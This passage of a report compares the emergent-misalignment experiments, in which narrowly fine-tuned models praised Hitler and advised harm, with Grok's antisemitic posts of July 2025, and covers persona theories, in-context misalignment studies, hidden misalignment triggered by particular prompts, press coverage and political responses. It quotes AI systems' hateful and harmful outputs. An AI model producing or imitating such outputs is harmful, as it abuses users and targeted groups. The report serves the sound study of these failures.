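They also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code by training it further on 10,000 examples of good answers, as OpenAI had done. Afterwards, about 0.1% of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were still misaligned, and about 0.4% with the code-like format, so the repair mostly worked. Mixing good data in from the start hid far more of the misalignment than it removed.

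In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which was meant to inoculate the models against misalignment. With no system prompt, the models seemed well behaved. The researchers then tried a range of system prompts, including one that combined two of the lines xAI had blamed for Grok's posts, on offending the politically correct and on matching a post's tone. That prompt produced especially high rates of misalignment, but it had no such effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1 or on one trained on secure code.

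### Why a generally bad character might be easier to learn

The leading explanation relies on the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes. In this view, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people in pretraining, and later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such characters.

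A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to write a certain piece of insecure code without mentioning the flaw. One such example doubles the odds that the assistant is malicious, and ten multiply them by 2^10, or about a thousand. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely move, which fits the classroom control. Training raises the probability of the answers in the data without literally calculating such odds, and Evans suggested that each step does so partly by making the assistant slightly more malicious.

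However, the calculation leaves out an assistant that is malicious only when it writes Python and kind the rest of the time, which would fit the training data just as well. Evans answers that the model would have seen few characters this strange in pretraining, and that a generally bad person who also writes bad code is much more familiar. He added in his talk that the fine-tuning data has no examples of good behaviour on other subjects, so nothing in it pushes the model towards the narrower character.

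*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* tested part of this idea. Anna Soligo, Turner and their colleagues found that a model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not work. For a weight change of the same size, the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, and small disturbances harmed it less, which explains why training would tend to find it. But the researchers acknowledge that their measures have little theory behind them and that they have not used them to predict how a new model will behave.

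The account explains the Hitler facts well, since all 90 answers fit a single familiar character. It is also consistent with an accidental result from Evans's group. After training on 19th-century bird names that people no longer use, a model wrote as though it lived in that century, called the electric telegraph a recent invention and expressed old-fashioned views about women.

### Where the account runs into trouble

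Even the insecure-code model usually gave normal answers, so training did not simply replace the assistant with a villain. Evans describes the result as a mixture in which the old helpful character sometimes answers and various bad ones answer at other times. That description is reasonable, but it makes the theory less precise because it leaves open how often each character should answer.

The bad character is not always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description almost every time. Copies trained on insecure code (the original case), security advice or legal advice chose the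 aligned one in every run, although they too gave many harmful answers.

Li's group challenged the persona account more directly. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar a question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar the question, the less misaligned the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary models told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a general evil character. Li's group sees emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned to whatever resembles it.

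Misalignment also depended on the form of the data. It fell by 52.5% on average when researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between models trained on advice and models trained on code. Removing the direction found in an insecure-code model from a model trained on bad medical advice raised the second model's misalignment from about 4% to 15%, instead of lowering it as expected.

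These findings do not rule out the persona account. A model could have several bad characters, each tied to particular subjects, and Wang's group had already found that different data strengthen different features. But an account that allows a separate character for each dataset explains less than one with a single bad character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two other theories. The first is that training on one feature also affects neighbouring features inside the model. The second is that the model becomes more obedient and reads hostile intentions into harmless questions.

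### Why results differ between laboratories

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models with public weights on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Evans plausibly suggests that a weaker model may not understand why unannounced security holes are bad. Bad medical advice is easier to recognise as harmful, and it misaligned all 12 models on the same test. This probably explains why Turner's group, which had not used code, found strong effects in very small models.

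The models that became misaligned usually did so only after they had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping the training early avoided the misalignment while keeping 93% of the skill on average. This did not work for models trained on medical advice, because they became misaligned much sooner. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment generally increased as a model fitted its training data more closely. They also found that it varied with the question asked, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted part of that variation.

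Some findings may come from accidents in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao's group trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The good advice seemed to correct the model within 40 examples and to protect it against the second round of bad advice. The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their objection is mainly to claims about how suddenly it appears and how easily it can be reversed.

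## Whether Grok's posts were a case of emergent misalignment

Grok praised Hitler although its maker had not wanted it to. This resembles the emergent misalignment experiments, and commentators made the connection within about a day. But emergent misalignment also requires that narrow, harmful fine-tuning caused the behaviour, and nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok had any. Its posts are mixed evidence on whether bad behaviour had spread to unrelated subjects.

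### How the outputs compare

Grok and the laboratory models both endorsed Hitler, and both sometimes did so mockingly. Wang and colleagues linked several of the internal features behind GPT-4o's misalignment to sarcasm, and a sarcastic character might choose a name like "MechaHitler".

Betley's group asked about subjects such as dinner guests and boredom, in questions that did not invite a bad answer, whereas most of the known exchanges with Grok involved loaded prompts, like the "Gigajew" question and the requests for fantasies about Will Stancil. Grok on 8 July therefore looks more like the jailbroken model in the original study, which accepted harmful requests, than the insecure-code model, which mostly refused them. The main exception is "Who is this lady?", an ordinary question that Grok answered with a remark about a Jewish surname.

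The targets differed too. The person a laboratory model's answer could have hurt was usually the user, as with the advice about sleeping pills. Other answers, such as those about enslaving humanity, were not aimed at anyone in particular. Grok, by contrast, abused third parties in public.

The laboratory models also have a measured rate of bad answers, and Grok does not. The closest substitute comes from *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. The researchers' software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic and none as an attack on somebody's identity, although Grok had attacked Jews repeatedly in July. The researchers warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them, so the figure is weak evidence about 8 July itself. It does suggest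 that Grok was not generally abusive in those months.

### The argument that a narrow push spread

Most commentators who suspected emergent misalignment thought it came from Grok's training. Musk wanted a chatbot that leaned less to the left, and they theorized that xAI had trained Grok to say things other chatbots avoid, perhaps using posts by X users whose politics Musk liked. Much of the text that says such things comes from the far right, so a model trained to say them may also pick up the writers' other opinions, including admiration for Hitler. xAI would not have needed any Nazi material to produce this effect, just as Betley's group needed none.

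The "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt could not have caused emergent misalignment by itself, because instructions don't change a model's weights. At most, it could be a sign of what xAI was also trying to achieve in training.

In July 2025 this argument rested on an analogy with insecure code. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) have since tested a much closer case in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers contained no slurs or conspiracy theories and passed OpenAI's moderation. When they asked the model what it thought about Black people, it replied that the remaining disparities were mostly due to skills and preferences, not discrimination. Another model, trained on only 62 ordinary business and finance questions with the same slant, said that the *Protocols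 of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that purports to reveal a Jewish plot to rule the world, "hit a nerve".

Those could be isolated replies to leading questions, so the researchers also asked eight open-ended ones of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time. A model trained on a conservative country-music fan's answers about songs did so 51% of the time, and the original GPT-4.1 never did.

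A mild political push can therefore spread to race, at least in GPT-4.1. But the economics model resisted conspiracy theories, and none of the examples that Graham and colleagues highlight praises Hitler. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the right-leaning model differed significantly from the original on only two of ten subjects. Real training usually includes plenty of ordinary data. Wang's group also found that fine-tuning on text by real people, rather than bad answers written by an AI, caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the new one had become slightly incoherent. If xAI had used posts from X, the effect might have been weaker than in the famous experiments.

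Two facts favour the theory. Grok's reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood came two days before the retired instructions returned. After the posts, X also issued a statement, quoted by Engadget, promising to "update the model where training could be improved". That suggests someone at the company thought training was involved, though the statement was written before xAI had finished its investigation.

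### No fine-tuning on record

The most obvious objection is that nobody has shown that xAI fine-tuned the model behind Grok's account just before 8 July. xAI denied that the model was at fault, and the private Grok's normal behaviour seemed to support the denial.

The private Grok's behavior is weaker evidence against emergent misalignment than it seems. If xAI had trained Grok on hostile exchanges from X, the resulting misalignment might have appeared only in hostile threads on X, like the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

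In the same researchers' test, two of the lines xAI blamed caused misalignment only in a GPT-4.1 already trained on insecure code. This is some evidence that the lines affected Grok because of a problem already in its weights. That problem may not have been emergent misalignment, though, because GPT-4.1 has had extensive safety training and Grok may have had less. The test also left out the neo-Nazi threads, which xAI considered essential to what happened.

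Another clue is how easily Grok changed character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models personalities such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. Personalities that came from training held up better against users' attempts to break them than those that came from a system prompt. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in some threads and gave ordinary answers in others, which looks more like a character it picked up from each thread than one it learned in training. But the insecure-code models also answered normally most of the time, so inconsistency doesn't rule out a fault in the weights.

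### Whether text in the prompt can do the same

If prompts alone can cause emergent misalignment, hidden training isn't needed to explain Grok's behaviour. Betley's group put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt and saw no misalignment. Graham and colleagues also found that prompting had a weaker effect than fine-tuning. Five of their economics examples in a system prompt changed GPT-4.1's answers on economics almost as much as fine-tuning did, but had little effect on its answers about other subjects.

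Later experiments with other models have had more success. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, gave three of Anthropic's Claude models five examples in which an assistant thinks of a number, and then asked them to pick 20 dinner guests. When the numbers were extremist codes such as 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler", Claude Sonnet 4.6 occasionally listed only Nazi leaders. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 chose somewhat darker guests but never produced such a list, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's choices didn't change. So a model can answer this question the way the insecure-code model did without any change to its weights. The odd format caused part of the effect, though, since even lucky numbers made Sonnet's guests slightly darker.

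The experiment most relevant to xAI's explanation is in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports into the prompt, presented either as examples of how the assistant replies or as documents to consult, and then asked general questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often after the examples than after the documents, which had almost no effect.

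The researchers then added an instruction to continue in the style of the material. With the investment documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. With safe documents, the same instruction had no effect. The effect required both harmful text and an instruction to continue in its style, and xAI said Grok had both.

Liu and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1, a later model than the one in use that July. When the harmful answers appeared as Grok's own earlier replies, with an instruction to continue in that style, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned for the investment material and 19.0% for the sports material. When the same text came from an outside tool, as search results do, the rate stayed below 2%. This fits xAI's remark that Grok reinforced leanings users had already triggered.

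A short system message telling the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence brought the rate down to zero in every test that included it. This makes another of xAI's changes look more important. In July 2025, the AI tester Wyatt Walls pointed out that xAI had removed some lines from Grok's public prompt about two days before the posts. Those lines told Grok to be cautious with X posts and web search results, and they might have offered similar protection.

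The effect depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model gave no harmful medical answers after 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, although it often reached its output limit while still reasoning and gave no answer at all. It is unknown whether the Grok of July 2025 was susceptible, but Grok 4.1's results make it plausible.

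Liu and colleagues use the term "in-context emergent misalignment" for models whose weights have not changed. If xAI's account is right, Grok's posts might fit this wider meaning. Even that may claim too much, since the misalignment in an antisemitic reply to an antisemitic thread has not spread from another subject. In one of their tests, Gemini searched a collection of harmful and safe documents and was instructed to continue in their style. It gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of questions about finance and 54.5% of questions about sports. On general questions, the finance documents led to misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, too rarely to distinguish reliably from chance.

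### Hostile threads and provocation

Plain imitation therefore explains much of what Grok wrote. Migliarini and colleagues read all 366 toxic Grok replies in their collection and found that in most of them, either a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a user's aggressive slang. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Pigeonholing*, that models reverse their position on controversial topics to match what the user, or the model itself, said earlier in the conversation.

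*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that models, especially larger ones, often wrote replies more toxic than the tweets in their prompts. This could help explain how a thread containing an insult to women ended with a remark about Jews. But it does not explain why Grok used that particular meme, which suggests the association was already strong in its weights.

A change in Grok's configuration also seems to have altered its answers on a later occasion. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4's answers on its website to a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudoscience varied wildly in October 2025. Two weeks later they showed a consistently high level of agreement, while the answers software developers got from the same model had not changed. This suggests xAI had changed the website's configuration and not the model's weights, though it did not document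 any change.

On the present evidence, imitation is the simplest explanation for most of the posts. It explains the Hollywood reply and the surname remark less well, and a bias in the model's weights may have contributed to them. But training that makes a model more right-wing, or too little safety training, could have caused such a bias without emergent misalignment.

### What would settle it

The decisive experiment would vary the weights and the instructions separately. xAI could run the weights Grok used on 8 July and an older copy on the same threads, with and without the retired instructions. If both copies praised Hitler only with the instructions, the instructions and threads would be enough to explain the posts. If only the newer copy praised him, training would be part of the cause. For this to be emergent misalignment, the newer copy would also have to give such answers to innocent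 questions on other subjects, and the training records would have to show narrow harmful data.

xAI has done part of this, since it tested the instructions line by line, but its statement gives the conclusion without the results.

| Evidence | What it would show | What xAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Model version behind the public account | Whether it shared its weights with the private Grok | Not named in the 12 July statement |
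| Training records for June and July 2025 | Whether there was a narrow push in training, and on what data | None; Musk announced only an improved Grok |
| Public system prompt and its history | Which public instructions applied, and when | Yes, on GitHub |
| The retired instructions | What the update added to the public prompt | Yes, in the statement |
| Full input behind each hateful reply | What users and search results contributed | No |

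*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses the prompt history to date the return of the "politically incorrect" line, in slightly different words, to 12 July. Three days later xAI deleted a line telling Grok that it never parroted "the crap from context", so by then the company had tried to stop the copying with an instruction. But on 8 July the public prompt on GitHub did not contain the instructions that xAI blamed for the posts.

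Research papers have mostly mentioned the posts in passing. Graham and colleagues list them as an example of fragile control over models. Neumann and colleagues list them as an example of the power of system prompts and attribute them to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the South Africa replies in May.

If Grok 3 was the model behind the July posts, only xAI can still run the missing experiment, because outsiders can no longer query that model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found large differences between Grok 3's and Grok 4.3's answers to questions about abortion, but could not determine whether xAI had intended them.

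## How the press and the public received each

### The first days of the Grok story

Grok's praise of Hitler became national news in the United States the same day. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an explainer from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists stories from 8 July by *The New York Times*, CBS News and *Rolling Stone*. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's updated Grok chatbot promoted the Holocaust and praised Adolf Hitler* (2025) is time-stamped 10:01 pm Eastern time, less than four hours after xAI shut the bot down.

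Reporters called the posts antisemitic without hedging, and the posts were explicit enough to leave little doubt. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok answered that he would "round them up, strip rights" and use "camps and worse", according to the *Times* report that Czopek cites. Musk was also an obvious person to blame. Czopek lists four headlines about the posts from 8 and 9 July, and all four name him.

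Press coverage then extended beyond the posts. On 9 July Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned. Nobody has shown that she left because of Grok, but reporters covered her resignation and the posts together. On 12 July an NPR host asked Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* what the week's events meant for X and where the platform was heading (NPR, 2025).

Other reporters usually cited as a precedent Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into praising Hitler in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down and apologised. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's posts did not surprise him, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The Intercept (2025) also pointed out that Grok was not the first chatbot to make racist remarks, and that Grok had since been telling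 users that the incident never happened.

### Who condemned the posts and who enjoyed them

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned Grok's output on the day of the posts as "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple", according to JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. NPR noted that the ADL had defended Musk, Grok's owner, earlier that year when many other Jewish organisations would not, so dislike of him is unlikely to explain the condemnation.

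The ADL objected both to what Grok wrote and to the reach of its posts on X. It warned that they would encourage the antisemitism "already surging on X and many other platforms". It also asked AI companies to hire experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language, who would be needed just as much for a private chatbot that used phrases like "every damn time". The ADL kept testing Grok, and OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) records the ADL's finding, about half a year later, that the chatbot was still bad at recognising and rebutting antisemitic material.

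Musk first responded lightly, writing "Never a dull moment on this platform," according to JNS. On 9 July, he then said that Grok had been too compliant with users.

Many members of the public took part in the episode as well as reacting to it. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video transcript, describes how screenshots of the first replies drew in more people who wanted to see what they could get Grok to write. Some got it to help spell out a slur, one letter per reply. The video's presenter looked up the account that had suggested the name "MechaHitler" and found posts going back years, including a promise to keep breaking things until Tay came back. Grok often contradicted itself that day, praising Hitler when baited and calling him a genocidal monster in follow-up replies, but people mostly shared the praise, so the press had to work from those posts.

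Some people were pleased. The columnist Tufekci (2025) recounts in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that after Grok 4 came out, users asked it to name in one word the group mainly responsible for mass migration to the West, and it answered "Jews". Gab's Andrew Torba congratulated the xAI team.

AI researchers at rival companies were angrier about xAI's working methods than about any particular post. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which describes how a developer tested a model. Fortune (2025) quotes him wondering which tests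 the company had run and whether it had run them properly. Both men worked for companies that gained from xAI's embarrassment, but anyone could check Marks's complaint that xAI hadn't published a report.

Specialists in antisemitism blamed the platform. Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, argue that Grok did not invent its language and that the posts were "far from surprising", since the same tropes were already circulating on X. The presenter of the 80,000 Hours video said he was not deeply concerned about chatbots using bad words, though he did not think them harmless. He worried more about how little control the company had over its own system, and saw Grok's posts as a warning about more capable systems that act on their own. Researchers had treated the laboratory finding in a similar way, which suggests that the people most worried about AI in general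 cared less than others about the antisemitism.

### How reporters covered the experiments

The press also quickly picked up the laboratory finding. Betley's group released the preprint on Monday 24 February 2025, and Owain Evans summarised it on X the next day. By Wednesday Ars Technica had published *Researchers puzzled by AI that admires Nazis after training on insecure code* (2025). Narayanan (2025) forwarded the story to a mailing list at Auburn University on Thursday, recommending it to faculty who worked on fine-tuning and explaining how models work.

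The emergent misalignment findings also reached general readers. Nolan (2025) covered them for Fortune on 4 March in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, which quotes a fine-tuned model calling Hitler a "misunderstood genius". The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the AI had "started praising Nazis". Several news organisations had thus published a chatbot's praise of Hitler four months before Grok's posts, and some of that praise resembled what Grok wrote on X on 8 July.

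Headlines about the emergent misalignment findings were about puzzled researchers or a strange machine rather than a company at fault. Evans had said that his group could not fully explain the result, so reporters wrote mainly about the mystery. Reporters did not know the cause of Grok's posts at first either, but they could point to a new line in the system prompt, an owner who had promised changes four days earlier, and a company that did not answer their questions.

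The people quoted differed in the same way. Nolan, The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Boing Boing's *What happened when researchers covertly trained ChatGPT to write insecure code?* quote only the research team and its paper. The models had insulted nobody outside the experiment, so reporters had no equivalent of Will Stancil to interview, and the ADL had no platform to criticize.

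Some reporters did look for a responsible company. Nolan asked the makers of the two most affected models for comment, and Futurism wrote to OpenAI and to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer. But those companies had only supplied the original models. Nolan told readers that the results came from a research setting and not from ordinary use of an AI app. Boing Boing was less careful, writing in its headline that researchers had trained "ChatGPT" and in its first line that "It also became a Nazi". Yet linking the world's most popular chatbot to Nazism did not set off anything like the reaction to Grok. This is modest evidence for the deployment explanation, since people who read past the headline would have learned that the researchers had produced the behaviour in purpose-built copies.

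### What the experts found surprising

Betley's group expected people to say that the result was obvious, so before publishing it asked AI safety researchers to judge how surprising each outcome on a long list would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the researchers did not know which were real. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

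When a user on X told Evans that the outcome seemed fairly straightforward, Evans replied that researchers surveyed in advance had not expected it. The user accepted the point but said he disagreed with the researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* collected this exchange and many others from that week. One commentator had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb its other preferences unpredictably, but said he was surprised anyway.

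The survey shows that a model's praise of Hitler could make a strong impression on experts when no member of the public had seen it. But the researchers were rating surprise, not alarm or anger. They were surprised that training a model on insecure code led it to praise Hitler. The same words from a model trained on Nazi pamphlets would presumably have surprised nobody. Grok's posts drew immediate condemnation even though Hall, Beacken and Becker all said that they were unsurprised. The survey therefore does not show whether experts would have been as upset by the laboratory answers as the public was by Grok's.

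Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented on both events. In February he called the emergent misalignment result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if teaching a model to write bad code also makes it bad in other ways, then good things are tied together inside the model, and developers may be able to get more useful work out of AI before it becomes dangerous. In July he wrote that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that an AI company would accidentally make its system call itself MechaHitler, he would have thought the person too pessimistic. Zvi quotes him blaming an industry that trains its models on "unfiltered sewage" to save a little money.

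Yudkowsky's first judgement was about what the experiment implied about how models work, and his second was about the carelessness of companies. He didn't mention Grok's audience in either. A researcher who deliberately causes a failure to study it is not careless, so at least some of the difference in reaction seems to come from who caused the behaviour and why, rather than from its content or the number of users.

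### The *Wall Street Journal* article about hatred of Jews

The laboratory output that most resembled Grok's posts appeared in a national newspaper eleven days before them. On 27 June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, an opinion piece by Berg and Rosenblatt (2025) of AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment. They report that they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, using OpenAI's own developer platform, and that this took twenty minutes and cost $10.

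They then asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the future it would like for various groups of people. The original GPT-4o gave only positive answers. The altered model sometimes described a world in which "Jews have been eradicated" or mobs burning Jewish businesses. It produced extremely hostile content about Jews more often than about any other group, and nearly five times as often as about black people. It gave hostile answers to 7% of questions about Muslims and 10% of questions about Arabs. Questions about white people produced the most worrying answers overall, though these ranged from hatred of white people to white supremacy.

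Berg and Rosenblatt's model also singled out Jews, and some of its answers were at least as violent as Grok's. This weakens the explanation that Grok drew more anger because it targeted Jews. Unlike Grok, however, the model did not accuse a named person or reply to anyone who might have been hurt.

The article was alarming in tone and blamed the whole industry. Berg and Rosenblatt compared language models to a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's stories on which developers paint a friendly face, and they argued that more of the usual training would only add more paint. They wanted new alignment methods, which their company researches. They had also shown the results to senators and White House staff. Yet when Grok began praising Hitler, neither NPR's report nor Czopek's explainer mentioned the article.

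### From the ICML conference to *Nature*

On Tuesday 15 July 2025, a week after Grok's posts, Betley's group presented the finding in a fifteen-minute slot in an alignment session at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. Their abstract mentions the enslavement of humans, deception and malicious advice, but not Nazis. The result was no longer new to specialists. In his workshop talk, Evans guessed that many listeners had seen it on Twitter and joked that February was "ancient history in AI times". The conference talk seems to have received no general news coverage.

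The longest journalistic account, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), appeared four weeks later, on 13 August. It describes the discovery as accidental. The team had been studying whether models can describe their own habits, and asked one it had trained on insecure code to rate its alignment with human values. The model gave itself 40 out of 100. Betley's wife and co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The murderous advice appeared only when the researchers moved on to harmless questions.

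Quanta also consulted outside experts. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, called the work evidence of "a huge problem in AI alignment that we aren't able to solve". Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, was worried that anyone who can keep training a released model can undo its alignment, but thought the finding would help researchers build better models. The article describes chatbots that praise Nazis but never mentions Grok, though it came out five weeks after the best-known case of a chatbot doing so. The Financial Times' *How AI models can optimise for malice* followed Quanta's account in September and repeated another of its examples, in which a model trained on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488, also became malicious.

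*Nature* published the experiments on 14 January 2026, according to Nature Asia's Japanese notice, almost eleven months after the preprint. An accompanying commentary had a title about AI models that "quickly go off the rails". The publisher's press release, which Mew reproduces in *AIs behaving badly*, does not mention Hitler, Nazis or Grok. Its main example is the claim that AI should enslave humans. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* led with the advice that a user who was tired of her husband should have him killed. Headlines in February 2025 had mentioned Nazis, but somebody who first read about the research in January 2026 could easily have missed that part of the findings.

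Experts who commented on the *Nature* version disagreed about how much it mattered outside the laboratory. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute accepted the method but argued that the danger was limited. He said that harmless training data almost never cause the effect, so it will rarely happen by accident, and that malicious people can already train a model to misbehave in any way they like. He added that companies that let customers fine-tune their models filter out harmful training data. However, OpenAI's platform had accepted Berg and Rosenblatt's insecure code, which counts against this last point.

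### Whether anyone connected the two

A few commentators connected the two events. On 9 July, the day after the posts, Zvi listed emergent misalignment among the possible causes and quoted a joke that xAI must have trained the new Grok on insecure code. Tufekci's column, written for *The New York Times* and reprinted elsewhere on 13 July, reached many more people. After describing Grok's posts she wrote, "This is not, however, only a Grok problem", and told readers that OpenAI's chatbot had started praising Hitler after a little fine-tuning on something unrelated. She argued that companies can nudge language models but not control them, citing Grok, the experiments and an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator, but she did not claim that Grok's posts and the experimental results had the same cause. In January 2026 Simon McCallum, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington,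 told the Science Media Centre that Musk's attempt to retrain Grok had made it call itself MechaHitler. Outsiders can only suspect this cause, but McCallum stated it as fact, and he wrongly dated the episode to the beginning of 2025.

These were exceptions. Czopek's explainer discusses Grok's training and instructions in some detail but does not mention the experiments. Reporters who needed a precedent for Grok could cite Tay, which readers could understand without an explanation of fine-tuning.

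No poll or article count appears to cover both events, so nobody can say how much more attention Grok received. View counts are missing as well. NPR called one of the Grok threads "widely-viewed" without giving a number. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has 34 reports on Grok's July posts, among them USA Today's *'MechaHitler'* (2025), but this is a minimum because it includes only articles that people submitted. Archives of this kind would also be a poor basis for comparison because they record harm that has already happened. When the OECD's monitor classified the ADL's January 2026 findings as an incident, one stated reason was that they described actual harms rather than potential risks. A laboratory experiment would normally fail that test, however many newspapers covered it.

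## How governments and lawmakers responded

### Turkey and Poland

Within two days of Grok's Hitler posts, a Turkish court banned a different set of Grok's replies, which had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and ridiculed religious values, as Dawn's *Grok under fire for posts praising Hitler, insulting Islam* (2025) reports. In Turkey, insulting the president is a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, and publicly denigrating the religious values of part of the population is a separate crime. A ban on these grounds would not depend on antisemitism or on how many people use X, and a person who posted the same insults could have faced one too. Combs later wrote in *EU raises concerns over Grok and hate speech* that the court had temporarily shut Grok down in Turkey, but Dawn's report from that week describes a block on particular posts.

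Poland's minister for digital affairs, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, to ask for an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Kroet's *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments*. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA's heaviest duties on very large platforms, so Gawkowski could not run such an investigation himself. He also said that Poland would consider banning the app, according to Swindle's *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, but Poland does not appear to have banned it.

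Kroet presents the Polish letter as a response to Grok's antisemitism, though Grok had also called Poland's prime minister a traitor that week. As an example of the antisemitism, Kroet cites a post in which Grok was "sceptical" that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. Kroet dates the post to 8 July, but US senators dated that remark to May. Some of the official reaction in July was thus to things Grok had written two months earlier, which had drawn much less attention at the time.

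### Two letters from Congress

Twenty members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Musk in the week of the posts. Tom Suozzi and Josh Gottheimer, both Democrats, led the letter with Don Bacon, the only Republican to sign it. In the letter, which Gottheimer's office published, the members told Musk to remove the offensive posts that were still visible and asked him seven questions.

Several of the questions were about training. The members asked what xAI had changed in Grok's "model parameters, training data, fine-tuning, or moderation systems" before Musk announced an improvement on 4 July, and whether xAI had trained Grok on material that promoted Nazi ideology or sexual violence. They also asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights, given how readily Grok wrote them once "certain filters" were gone. They asked much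 less about testing, mainly what safeguards xAI had in place when it first released Grok.

The question about Nazi material would have been a poor way to find out whether training was at fault, because Betley's group had used none in its experiment. The members did not mention that experiment, though it had been in the news four months earlier.

Fourteen senators and two representatives, led by the Democrat Jacky Rosen and the Republican James Lankford, signed a second letter, dated 21 July, that was mainly about testing (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked which tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, and whether any of them check for antisemitism or for encouragement of violence against Jews. They also asked whether those tests had given any warning before the updates of 14 May and 4 July and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway. Other questions were about what xAI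 does to exclude or limit antisemitic content in its training data and, perhaps sarcastically, whether it planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" one, in which antisemitic comments would be a feature and not a bug.

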